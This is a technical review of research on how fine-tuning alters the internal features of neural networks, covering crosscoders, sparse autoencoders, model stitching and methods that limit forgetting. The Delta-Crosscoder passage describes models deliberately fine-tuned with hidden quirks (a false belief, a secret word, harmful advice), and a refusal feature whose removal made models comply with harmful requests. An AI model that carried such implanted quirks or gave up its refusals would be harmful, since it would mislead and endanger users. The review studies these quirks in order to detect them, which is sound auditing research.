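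The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a shared concept into two features. If the concept's vectors both have length 1 and its activation is 1, a single shared feature has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. Separate features for the base and fine-tuned models have a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared feature, and the count can include one concept lost and one gained although nothing has changed.

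Minder and colleagues detect these errors with latent scaling. For a feature that looks new, they find the multiple β of its fine-tuned vector that best fits the base model's embeddings, by minimising

Σᵢ ‖β fⱼ(xᵢ) dⱼᶠ − hᵇ(xᵢ)‖².

They do the same for the fine-tuned model and divide the first β by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the fine-tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means both models contain it equally. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is 0.3. They also calculate the ratio separately for the part of the embeddings the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses. A high ratio in the reconstruction indicates decoupling, and a high ratio in the missed part indicates shrinkage.

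They tested this on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, comparing the pretrained model with its chat version. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most of them failed the test. A BatchTopK crosscoder limits the number of active features instead of penalising the length of their vectors, so a shared concept uses one place in the limit and a split concept uses two. Most of its apparently new features passed the test. Many were easy to interpret, including one that responds to questions about the model's own feelings and one that responds to false statements by the user.

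Minder and colleagues tested whether these features mattered for the chat model's behaviour. They added groups of features to the base model's embeddings, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions differed from the chat model's own. With BatchTopK, adding the half of the candidate features with the highest Δ removed 50% of the difference over the first nine scored tokens, while adding the other half removed 6%. With L1, adding features with a high Δ reduced the difference no more than adding the rest.

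Even a good crosscoder misses much of the change. Over whole responses, the part of the embeddings it failed to reconstruct accounted for slightly more of the difference in behaviour than the part it reconstructed. A crosscoder also cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to respond to different inputs, because it uses the same feature activations for both models.

Features that only the base model uses are the most relevant to bystander concepts, because fine-tuning may have removed them. Minder and colleagues concentrated on features of the chat model and left the base-only features largely unexplored. Decoupling can make a shared concept look lost as easily as it can make one look new, so apparently lost features need the same checks.

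### Crosscoders designed to find differences

An ordinary crosscoder may also miss real differences. Features that both models use reduce two reconstruction errors at once, so training favours them over features that only one model uses. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) addressed this with a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which reserves some features for each model by keeping their vectors at zero in the other model, and lets both models use the rest.

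Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the new crosscoder on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. It found more of these 102 than an ordinary crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary was small, but it usually produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts that it assigned to one model, and others matched no concept at all. The researchers consider the extra false positives worth accepting in safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than checking a false alarm.

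They then compared two chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Among other features, they found one in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. To check whether a feature was exclusive to one model, they translated its vector into the other model's space with a separately trained linear map, added it to the activations and compared the effects on the text. The effects differed more often for reserved features than for the most one-sided features of an ordinary crosscoder.

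This design is better for finding differences than for counting them, because the researchers choose in advance how many exclusive features each model gets. Two nearly identical models would still each get a full set. The researchers also compared models from different developers, so the study provides no direct evidence about fine-tuning.

Delta-Crosscoder is a version for narrow fine-tuning, which tends to cause small changes that add little to the reconstruction error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss that measures how well the crosscoder predicts the difference between the two embeddings:

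‖(hᶠ − hᵇ) − (Dᶠ − Dᵇ)z‖²,

where the columns of Dᶠ and Dᵇ are the feature vectors for the two models. They reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared features and exclude those from this term, so only the other 80% can explain the difference. The training text includes responses that each model wrote to general prompts, because fine-tuning is likely to have more effect on such text.

The researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten models that earlier researchers had fine-tuned to have a known quirk, such as a false belief about baking, a secret word or a tendency to give harmful advice. For each model, they took the three features with the largest relative length in the fine-tuned model. They added each feature's vector to the model's activations or subtracted it, and checked whether the quirk became stronger or weaker. Delta-Crosscoder found a feature connected with the quirk in all ten models.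 An earlier crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded in six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders in four or five.

In the models fine-tuned on harmful advice, the method found a second feature that controlled refusals. Adding its vector made the models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. Training on bad financial or medical advice thus seems to have changed how the models encode refusal, a bystander concept.

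Not every feature found this way was new. Adding the vector for harmful advice to the original model made it misbehave too, which Kassem and colleagues interpret as a capability that was present but inactive. The same intervention made the original model endorse the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. Without the vector, the model disagreed with this claim, so the vector may have supplied the belief instead of activating an existing one. Inducing a behaviour in the original model is therefore weak evidence that the model already encoded it.

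The researchers also applied the method to two identical copies of a Llama model. On a scale where 0.5 means a feature has equal length in both models, all features outside the shared part fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not produce false differences. But this is an easy test, because identical models give identical embeddings. A harder test would compare a model with a copy trained a little longer on general text, because the copy's embeddings would differ even though it had no quirk to find.

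### Predicting which subjects get worse

A list of changed features would be more useful if it could predict lost performance. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) developed MNEME for this purpose in *Reviving Your MNEME*. They trained a BatchTopK crosscoder on about 200 million tokens of general text and identified features that became stronger or weaker. A language model then described each feature and assigned it a subject. They compared these subjects with the ones in which the modified model did worse on a multiple-choice test.

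MNEME was first applied to three language models after unlearning, a form of training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. The reported accuracies were 96%, 98% and 92%, compared with 47% for random guesses, although the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 95%. Unlearning deliberately damages certain knowledge, so these results may not carry over to ordinary fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning a Qwen model on insecure code was a closer test. In the results table, MNEME has an accuracy of 92.2%, a precision of 91.5% and a recall of 63.0% on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. Most of the subjects it flagged had therefore declined, but it missed more than a third of the declines.

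MNEME's accuracy of 92.2% is hard to trust and is not comparable with the baselines' 50.0% and 46.2%, because the rows of the table cannot all use the same definitions. Both baselines have a precision of 100% and an accuracy equal to their recall, which is possible only if every subject had declined. But MNEME's precision of 91.5% means that at least one subject had not declined. Recall is more informative for someone who wants to avoid unnoticed losses.

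In another experiment, Kassem and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on Alpaca, a harmless set of instructions. Such training can weaken a model's safety behaviour. MNEME detected features associated with harmful output with 92.9% accuracy. A language model that predicted the side effects from the subject of the training, without access to the features, reached 94.1%. The crosscoder therefore provided no advantage for a well-known side effect. Its value would lie in finding unexpected effects, which are the hardest to verify.

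### When base-model features generalise better

Unlabelled features can also reveal changes in how a model encodes the target concept. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to distinguish AI-generated text from human writing. They then used the same labelled examples to train simple classifiers on sparse features from three sources: the base model with its existing SAEs, the base model with SAEs adapted to the detection texts, and the fine-tuned model with SAEs adapted to it.

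The table shows AUC multiplied by 100. The first column covers held-out text from the training collection, and the other three cover text from different distributions.

| Source of features | COLING dev | COLING devtest | COLING test | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, existing SAEs | 97.1 | 96.2 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Base model, adapted SAEs | 97.8 | 96.7 | 95.9 | 95.3 |
| Fine-tuned model, adapted SAEs | 99.5 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 91.7 |

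Features from the fine-tuned model were best on familiar text, but base-model features did better on unfamiliar text, by more than 11 points on the COLING test set. Adapting the SAEs without changing the model slightly improved the results, so the decline probably came from fine-tuning the model. On RAID, however, which covers many text generators, the fine-tuned model's features had a slightly higher F1 score than the base model's, 92.5 against 92.3 with the existing SAEs.

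This could mean that fine-tuning weakened general signs of AI-generated text in favour of ones that work only on the training collection. But the general signs may still be there. Dugan and colleagues trained all their classifiers on the original collection, which favours features that separate that collection's text almost perfectly over features that would generalise better. Training new classifiers on labelled text from the unfamiliar collections would help to show whether the general signs were lost or the original classifiers did not use them.

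## Repeated training: similar accuracy with different internal features

Two fine-tuned models can get the same score while relying on different cues. For example, one classifier might tell cows from camels by the animal's shape and another by the background.

| Photograph | Shape classifier | Background classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | Cow | Cow |
| Camel on sand | Camel | Camel |
| Cow on sand | Cow | Camel |
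| Camel on grass | Camel | Cow |

If the test set contains only cows on grass and camels on sand, both classifiers score 100%. If 5% of the photographs show cows on sand or camels on grass, the background classifier still scores 95%. On those photographs alone, it scores 0% and the other classifier scores 100%.

Such a gap proves that the classifiers use different cues, but their embeddings may still contain the same cues. For example, both models might encode shape on axis 1 and background on axis 2, with head weights of (1, 0) in one model and (0, 1) in the other.

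### One hundred fine-tuning runs of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT language model 100 times on MNLI, varying only the order of the training examples and the random initial weights of the classification head. They then tested every run on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words.

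The table gives accuracy on MNLI and on five constructions for which this shortcut fails. The examples are invented but follow the patterns in HANS. In each example, the first sentence does not imply the second.

| Test | Example | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | – | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| Subject and object swapped | The pilot thanked the singer. The singer thanked the pilot. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
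| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the pilot thanked the singers. The singers thanked the pilot. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | The guards thanked the singer who the pilot knew. The singer thanked the pilot. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction | The guards thanked the singer and the pilot. The singer thanked the pilot. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | The singer was thanked by the pilot. The singer thanked the pilot. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

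Random guessing would score 50% on HANS, so even the best runs were only modestly better than chance, and most were worse. When the shortcut gave the right answer on sentences of this type, all runs scored between 93% and 98%, so the better runs were not simply rejecting every pair.

On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the MNLI examples. They would have agreed on only about 72% if their errors had been independent. All 100 runs were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and wrong on 526. This agreement on familiar data did not guarantee that the runs would also agree on syntax.

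McCoy and colleagues conclude that the runs learned highly variable representations of syntax, but they tested only the models' outputs. Merchant and colleagues found that fine-tuning BERT on MNLI lowered its probing score for grammatical dependencies by half a point. The 100 models may therefore have encoded syntax about equally well but differed in how much they used it. Probing all 100 models and comparing the results with their HANS scores could help settle whether they did.

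The difference between the runs extends to their weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes how Juneja and colleagues later analysed the same 100 models, looking for paths through weight space along which the loss stays low. Grouping the models connected by such paths produced essentially the same two groups as their scores on the lexical-overlap part of HANS. This is consistent with McCoy and colleagues' explanation that the loss has many minima that fit the training data equally well, and that small chance differences in training determine which one a run reaches.

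Choosing the run with the best score on the target task may not help. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of BERT-base and BERT-large on MRPC, a paraphrase task. Across the BERT-base runs, the error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 points. Most of that variation came from the particular test examples, since the estimated standard deviation over the whole distribution was 0.21 points. The top 15% of runs on the validation set beat the average by only 0.09 points on the test set. For BERT-large, the estimated standard deviation over the whole distribution was much higher, at 2.08 points, so stability in one model is weak evidence of stability in another.

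### Features that recur across runs

Before BERT existed, *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) compared the internal features of four image networks trained on ImageNet from different random weights. The networks' accuracies fell between 58.65% and 58.84%. For each unit (one channel or coordinate of a layer) in one network, the researchers looked for the unit in another network whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

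Many units had no close counterpart. The share of units with no match above a correlation of 0.5 was 17% in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. By this measure, networks with almost identical accuracy had mostly different units in their middle layers.

Individual units can fail to match even when two networks contain exactly the same information. Suppose network A has eight units, each representing one of eight independent features. Each unit in network B adds or subtracts all eight features with equal weight, with the signs chosen so that the eight combinations are mutually orthogonal. Each unit in A then has a correlation of ±1/√8, or about ±0.35, with each unit in B. No unit has a match above 0.5, yet a rotation converts A's embedding into B's without error.

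Li and colleagues found some evidence of such mixing. They predicted each unit in one network from a small weighted set of units in another. An average of 4.7 units was enough for a fairly good prediction in the first layer, and 2.5 in the second. They conclude that networks learn common low-dimensional subspaces but choose different axes within them. This conclusion is much weaker for the third to fifth layers, where predictions were poor even when they used all units. They could not tell whether the features there were unique to each network or the fitting procedure had failed.

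Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, linked the features that networks share to the mistakes they share. They trained 20 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, each on its own random selection of 45,000 images. The networks' average accuracy was 84.5%. They took the 50 directions with the most variance in each network's last-layer embeddings and grouped directions whose values correlated strongly across networks. The 1,000 directions formed 680 groups, and they treated each group as a feature.

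A few features occurred in many images, while many others occurred in few. The more images contained a feature, the more networks had learned it. Pairs of networks that shared many features reliably made many of the same mistakes, but pairs that shared few features varied widely in how many mistakes they had in common.

If this pattern carries over to fine-tuning, a bystander concept that is rare in the new data is the most likely to survive in one run but not another. But Jiang and colleagues gave each network different images as well as a different seed, so some of the variation came from the data. The number of features also depends on their correlation threshold, which they set so that the top 10% of correlations counted as matches.

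### Model stitching and the case for convergence

Some evidence suggests that successful networks are more alike than comparisons of units imply. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, tested whether the upper layers of one network could work with the lower layers of another. They froze both networks and trained only a simple connecting layer s between them, usually a linear map applied separately at each position in the image. The stitching penalty is

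penalty = minₛ error(top_A(s(bottom_B(x)))) − error(A),

where bottom_B computes the embedding in network B, and top_A turns an embedding into the final prediction in network A. A penalty of zero means that network A performs as well with B's embedding as with its own.

The stitching penalty was at most about 3 points at any layer for networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights, and at most about 5 points for ImageNet networks trained with and without labels. CKA was less consistent. In one comparison of supervised and unsupervised networks on CIFAR-10, it ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points.

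A flexible connecting layer could produce a low penalty by learning the task itself. To test for this, Bansal and colleagues connected an untrained network to a trained one. The penalty was high, especially in the later layers, so the connecting layer could not make up for an embedding that lacked the necessary information.

Two networks can pass this test without having the same features. In the cow and camel example, network A might encode only shape and network B only background. A connecting layer can feed B's background value into A's upper layers as if it were shape. If the test set contains only cows on grass and camels on sand, the stitched network makes no mistakes and the penalty is zero, although the two embeddings have no feature in common. To expose the difference, the test set must include photographs such as camels on grass.

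Stitching is also insensitive to features that the task doesn't need, which Bansal and colleagues count as an advantage. If someone added 1,000 coordinates of random noise to an embedding, CKA would fall, but a connecting layer could discard the noise. For the same reason, stitching on the target task would not detect the loss if fine-tuning erased a bystander concept entirely.

The method can show whether training preserves unrelated concepts when the upper layers come from a network that uses those concepts. In one such experiment, Bansal and colleagues trained a network only to separate animals from objects, then connected its lower layers to the upper layers of a network trained on all ten classes. The first half of the two-class network's layers worked about as well as the ten-class network's own, although the two-class labels never distinguished a cat from a dog. The later layers did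 worse. This agrees with the other evidence that narrow labels mainly suppress information near the output.

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is the broader claim that models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become larger and more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. If it is true, models with similar general abilities should share many of their main features. They may still differ in minor features, and measures of overall similarity can miss those differences. The hypothesis also concerns models trained on broad data, and fine-tuning on a narrow task could make similar models diverge.

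### Identical outputs from different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that good performance may not require good internal organisation. It challenges the belief that representations improve with scale, citing Huh and colleagues among the sources of that belief. The paper compares small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture, so researchers can check its output on every possible input. They can also display each internal unit as an image.

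One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Users selected the parents of the next generation from 15 pictures at a time, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the weights and connections of the networks that generated them. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network to a standard layered form. They then gave a second network the same layers with random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. The two networks' pictures looked the same.

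The two networks' internal images differed. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate units corresponded to parts such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's arrangement a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network compute what could be a single concept, and entangled because changing one concept also disturbs others.

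They then varied one weight at a time. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open the mouth or close one eye while the rest of the skull stayed recognisable. The same kind of change in the trained network distorted the picture and nearly always broke its symmetry. The difference remained when they changed many weights at once along random directions, so it does not depend on treating individual weights as meaningful.

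This is a stronger case than the cows and camels example because the two networks give the same output for every test input. Their outputs diverge only when their weights change, as happens in fine-tuning. Two models with the same outputs could therefore lose different concepts unrelated to the new labels, even when researchers train both on the same labels.

The experiment provides only indirect evidence for that possibility, because fine-tuning moves many weights in directions that reduce a loss, while the sweeps moved weights without regard to any loss. The networks being compared also differed in more than their training method. Evolution had built the skull from a small set of connections, with only 24 distinct internal patterns, and the conversion filled the remaining places with copies. A network with fewer working parts could give tidier results regardless of how it was trained.

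Kumar and colleagues call the setting a toy domain. Each network draws one picture, with no pretraining and no unseen data. They offer much less evidence from language models. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but failed all three with three chickens, two ducks and four geese. That is consistent with separate mechanisms for the same sum, but it could also mean that one mechanism received poorer input. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such errors can disappear in larger models, but argue that the fractured structure might remain.

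### Variance and use

The size of a feature in an embedding is also a poor guide to whether the model computes it. In 2024, Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to report several features of the same input. They found that simpler features and those learned earlier took up more of the embedding's variance, even when the networks computed all of them equally well. Two runs that learn the same features in a different order could therefore have embeddings that look very different.

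For example, let a and b be independent features equal to +1 or −1. One model encodes them as (3a, 0.3b) and another as (0.3a, 3b). Feature a accounts for 99% of the variance in one model and 1% in the other. With a noise level of 0.05 on each axis, a classifier could read both features almost perfectly from either embedding. Yet without the noise, the CKA between the models is

CKA = (0.9² + 0.9²) / (3⁴ + 0.3⁴) = 0.02.

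By this measure, the two models have almost nothing in common, but they would be equivalent under a stitching layer, which can rescale each axis. Jiang and colleagues' method has a related weakness. It keeps only the 50 directions with the most variance, so it can count a feature as absent when a network computes it reliably but encodes it with little variance.

### How far sparse autoencoders agree with themselves

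Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) list a model's features, but the list differs between SAEs trained on the same model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several SAEs on identical activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They then matched the features of two SAEs one to one, making the matched vectors as similar as possible overall. They did this once with the encoder vectors, which detect the features, and once with the decoder vectors, which reconstruct them. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

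Two dictionaries for one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their 32,768 entries. Two for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 entries each, shared 30%. A researcher who did not know that both Llama dictionaries described the same model could have concluded that 70% of the features in one of them were new.

When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Larger SAEs overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Some of the unmatched features had clear meanings, which an automatic test confirmed. One SAE therefore lacks many interpretable features that another would contain.

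In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) investigated what the unmatched entries represent. They trained 96 SAEs on a middle layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each entry reappeared in the other dictionaries, again with a cosine threshold of 0.7. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. About 52% of entries were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

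The unstable entries mostly responded to surface patterns such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. They were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To compensate for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable entries as stable ones. Removing the unstable entries still did much less damage to the reconstruction of the embeddings and to GPT-2's next-word predictions.

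Unstable entries rarely reappeared individually, but the subspace they spanned in one dictionary closely fitted the unstable entries in another. Li and colleagues gave the same explanation for unmatched units in image networks. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data in which 80 features had their own directions and 20 shared a two-dimensional plane. SAEs recovered the 80 features almost every time. They also recovered the plane, but divided it differently with each seed, so features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the dictionaries.

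The result for GPT-2 is less precise than the artificial one. The effective dimension of the unstable entries was about 59 to 65% of the embedding's dimension, so they shared a large region rather than a narrow plane. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this mechanism may not explain every unstable feature. A feature with a small average effect on next-word prediction can still be important, because a concept that matters only in rare texts barely affects an average over all texts.

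The share of unstable entries also depends on the type of SAE. Dictionaries trained with the older L1 penalty had almost none (0.3%), but they explained less of the variance in the embeddings than the standard dictionaries did at a similar level of sparsity (83% versus 89%). About 8% of entries in the standard dictionaries were still unstable after training was extended to 10 billion tokens.

Similar directions don't guarantee similar effects either. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Karl Li (2026) removed a feature from the activations of an image model, then separately removed its closest match from another SAE trained on the same layer. He counted the two as equivalent if the difference between their effects on the model's output was at most half the size of the first feature's effect. Depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, 12 to 70% of matched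 pairs met this criterion. None did when he shuffled the matches or used SAEs with random directions.

In a further check, he kept the directions of an SAE but swapped the parts that determine when each feature is active. Every pair then had a direction cosine of 1, yet none passed the test. So two dictionary entries can point the same way but respond to different parts of an image. Matching by direction alone can overstate agreement, while the instability of dictionaries understates it.

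### A baseline for claims of different feature sets

A low match rate between two models is hard to interpret without the match rate between two SAEs trained on one of those models. Suppose a comparison detects a shared feature with probability r, and the two models share a fraction q of their features. The expected match rate is then about qr, so dividing the observed rate by r gives an estimate of q. The hypothetical results below use an r of 30%, the same as for Llama 3 8B.

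| Comparison | Observed matches | Estimated share in common |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, two SAE seeds | 30% | 100% |
| Two fine-tuning runs, same labels | 27% | 90% |
| Two fine-tuning runs, different labels | 24% | 80% |

The difference in the last row is 20% after correction for the SAEs, compared with 76% before. Half of the 20% also occurs between runs with the same labels, so the choice of labels could explain only about 10 percentage points. Distinguishing that remainder from chance would require several runs of each kind.

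The calculation assumes that all shared features are equally easy to match and that there are no accidental matches. Neither assumption is quite true, because features reappear at widely varying rates. The 30% baseline is also not universal, since the average for GPT-2 is 75%. Researchers therefore have to measure the baseline for the same layer, dictionary size, training length and matching rule as in their main comparison. Fixed dictionaries and crosscoders avoid matching but have the drawbacks already described.

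A missing dictionary entry for a single bystander concept is a reason to investigate further. If the entry also disappears when the researcher retrains the SAE on the base model, fine-tuning may not be the cause. If the entry appears consistently in SAEs trained on the base model but is missing from several trained on the fine-tuned model, the researcher can refit a probe to test whether the concept is now represented by a combination of other entries. Repeating the fine-tuning with new seeds then helps show whether the labels caused the change or it was specific to one run.

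## Training changes that test whether the loss can be avoided

Researchers can change the training method to test whether a model must lose other information when it learns a target. If another method reaches the same accuracy on the target and keeps more of the unrelated concepts, the extra loss was avoidable. Target accuracy must be similar because a model that has learned less of the new task has usually also changed less.

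### Training the head first

A new classification head usually starts with random weights. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, argue that this random start is itself a cause of damage. They analyse a linear model whose prediction is v·Bx, where the matrix B turns the input x into an embedding and v is the head. With squared error and a step size of η, one gradient step on an example with label y changes B by

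−2η (v·Bx − y) v xᵀ.

The gradient step on a training input x changes the embeddings only of inputs that are not orthogonal to x, so any input orthogonal to all the training inputs keeps its old embedding. The step also grows with the prediction error, which is large while the head is random. By the time the head fits the training data, it is fitted to the changed embeddings, so it gives wrong answers for inputs whose embeddings stayed the same.

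For example, suppose the embedding is a single number, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and the head multiplies it by v. Pretraining has set b₁ and b₂ to 1. The correct output is x₁ + x₂, so the model is right on every input when v = 1. Every fine-tuning example is the input (1, 0) with the label 1. Gradient descent with very small steps then keeps v² − b₁² constant and never changes b₂.

| Starting head | Final head | Final b₁ and b₂ | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
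|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 and 1 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 and 1 | 1 | 1.82 |
| 1, from training the head first | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three models fit the training data, but only the last handles the second coordinate correctly. Refitting the head would not repair the other two, because their embeddings now weight the coordinates unequally. In the feature-reader model of Masip and colleagues, a feature absent from the new data is safe because its vector does not change. Here, an unchanged vector causes errors because the head has adapted to features that did change.

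Kumar and colleagues then compared three methods on pretrained image models: training all the weights, starting from a random head; training only the head; and training the head first and then all the weights. They tested each model on images like the training images and on images from a different distribution with the same labels. Each cell below gives the accuracy on images like the training images, then the accuracy on the different distribution, in percent.

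| Training images | Shifted test images | All weights | Head only | Head first, then all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | STL photographs | 97.3 / 82.4 | 91.8 / 85.1 | 97.5 / 90.7 |
| 17 kinds of animal | Other varieties of the same animals | 97.1 / 77.8 | 96.5 / 82.2 | 97.8 / 82.6 |
| Sketches | Photographs, clip art and paintings | 84.5 / 55.5 | 89.4 / 79.7 | 91.6 / 80.7 |
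| Satellite images of North America | Africa and Europe | 56.5 / 32.0 | 49.1 / 36.6 | 51.8 / 36.8 |
| Average of 6 training sets | Average of 10 shifted sets | 85.1 / 59.3 | 82.9 / 66.2 | 85.7 / 68.9 |

On CIFAR-10, training the head first left accuracy on familiar images almost unchanged and raised accuracy on the shifted ones by 8.3 points. But on the satellite images, the same method lowered accuracy on the target task by 4.7 points.

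Stopping training earlier did not eliminate the loss. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test images to choose the stopping point and learning rate, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy on those images, compared with 67.1% for head-only training. Full fine-tuning did better when the pretrained features were poor or the shift was very small.

Direct measurements of the embeddings support training the head first better than they support the theory behind it. In the animal experiment, full fine-tuning moved the embeddings of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but the embeddings of shifted images moved 89% as far. Training the head first cut both distances to about a twentieth.

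These tests also measure prediction of the target labels on unfamiliar images, so they show how well the target concept generalises but not whether the embedding kept concepts that the labels don't cover.

### Penalising changes to the embedding

In *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the image encoder of CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, on one of ten datasets at a time. The datasets included car models, textures, traffic signs, satellite images and house numbers. The researchers then tested concepts from the other datasets with refitted probes, and they call a drop in the probes' accuracy on those datasets "concept forgetting".

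CLIP can also classify images without a trained classifier by comparing an image's embedding with the text embeddings of the class names. Mukhoti and colleagues did not rely on this test because the text embeddings, like a frozen probe, do not adjust when fine-tuning moves the image embeddings. The two can stop matching even if the image embeddings still hold the information needed to distinguish the classes.

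Their remedy, LDIFS, adds a penalty to the cross-entropy loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λ · (1/N) Σᵢ ‖Φ(xᵢ) − Φ₀(xᵢ)‖²,

where Φ₀(x) joins the embeddings from five points in the original network into one long vector, Φ(x) does the same for the network in training, and N is the number of training images. An older method, L2SP, penalises changes to the weights instead. LDIFS allows the weights to move as long as the embeddings of the training images stay close to the originals.

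The table averages results over the ten fine-tuning datasets and also lists house numbers separately, because ordinary training on that dataset caused the largest drop in accuracy on the others. A class-name head starts from CLIP's text embeddings, and a trained head is trained before the rest of the model. Changes are in probe accuracy on the other datasets, in percentage points.

| Method | Starting head | Target accuracy | Change on other datasets | House numbers, target | House numbers, change on others |
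|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Class names | 91.9% | −4.4 | 97.3% | −11.1 |
| Ordinary | Trained | 91.6% | −2.6 | 97.5% | −8.7 |
| L2SP | Class names | 90.8% | −1.6 | 96.5% | −2.8 |
| L2SP | Trained | 90.7% | +0.3 | 96.5% | −2.1 |
| LDIFS | Class names | 92.0% | +0.5 | 97.0% | −0.7 |
| LDIFS | Trained | 91.7% | +0.9 | 97.0% | −0.3 |

With the class-name head, LDIFS matched ordinary training's accuracy on the target and turned an average loss of 4.4 points into a small gain, which means most of the forgetting was avoidable. L2SP also prevented most of it but scored about a point lower on the target, so part of its benefit may come from learning less. LDIFS also lost some target accuracy on traffic signs, where it scored 97.8% with a trained head, against 98.5% for ordinary training.

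Ordinary training caused a lot of forgetting even when it started from the class-name head, which is already a reasonable classifier, so a random head is not the only cause of the damage. Training the head first reduced the average loss by about 40%, which is useful, but the penalty reduced it much more.

The penalty uses only the fine-tuning images, yet the embeddings of other datasets also stayed close to the originals, which is encouraging for anyone who lacks the pretraining data. Preserving only the last layer worked much less well. The penalty is stricter than necessary for keeping concepts readable, because it would also penalize a rotation that left every concept readable. However, this strictness makes old probes and stored embeddings more likely to keep working.

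The results extend imperfectly to other image models. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, a masked autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of images, lost 5.1 points on five other datasets with ordinary training and 0.9 with LDIFS and a trained head. Larger versions of each model lost less. The other datasets are sometimes related to the target, since two contain digits and two contain satellite images, so some of the average gains may be transfer between similar tasks. However, fine-tuning on satellite images with LDIFS also raised accuracy on house numbers by 3.0 points, and those tasks have little in common.

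### Shorter training for text embeddings

For text-embedding models, the simplest change is to train less. In *Advancing Semantic Caching for LLMs with Domain-Specific Embeddings and Synthetic Data*, Gill, Cechmanek and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 149-million-parameter version of ModernBERT for semantic caching, which means storing answers and reusing one when a new question's embedding is close enough to an old question's. They trained it on 323,491 pairs of questions from the website Quora, labelled as duplicates or not, using a contrastive loss that concentrated on the pairs that were hardest for the model.

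After six epochs, precision was 22% higher than the base model's on Quora but 8% lower on medical questions. Precision is the share of pairs judged to be duplicates that really are. With one epoch and a cap of 0.5 on the size of the gradient, precision on medical questions rose by 4% instead.

The shorter run sacrificed little or no precision on the target dataset, Quora. It raised precision there by 20 percentage points, from 64% to 84%. Gill and colleagues do not say whether the 22% gain after six epochs is in percentage points or relative to the starting value. If it is in points, precision would have reached 86%, so the extra five epochs would have added two points on Quora while lowering precision on medical questions by about 12. If it is relative, precision would have reached only 78%, and the longer run would have been worse on both.

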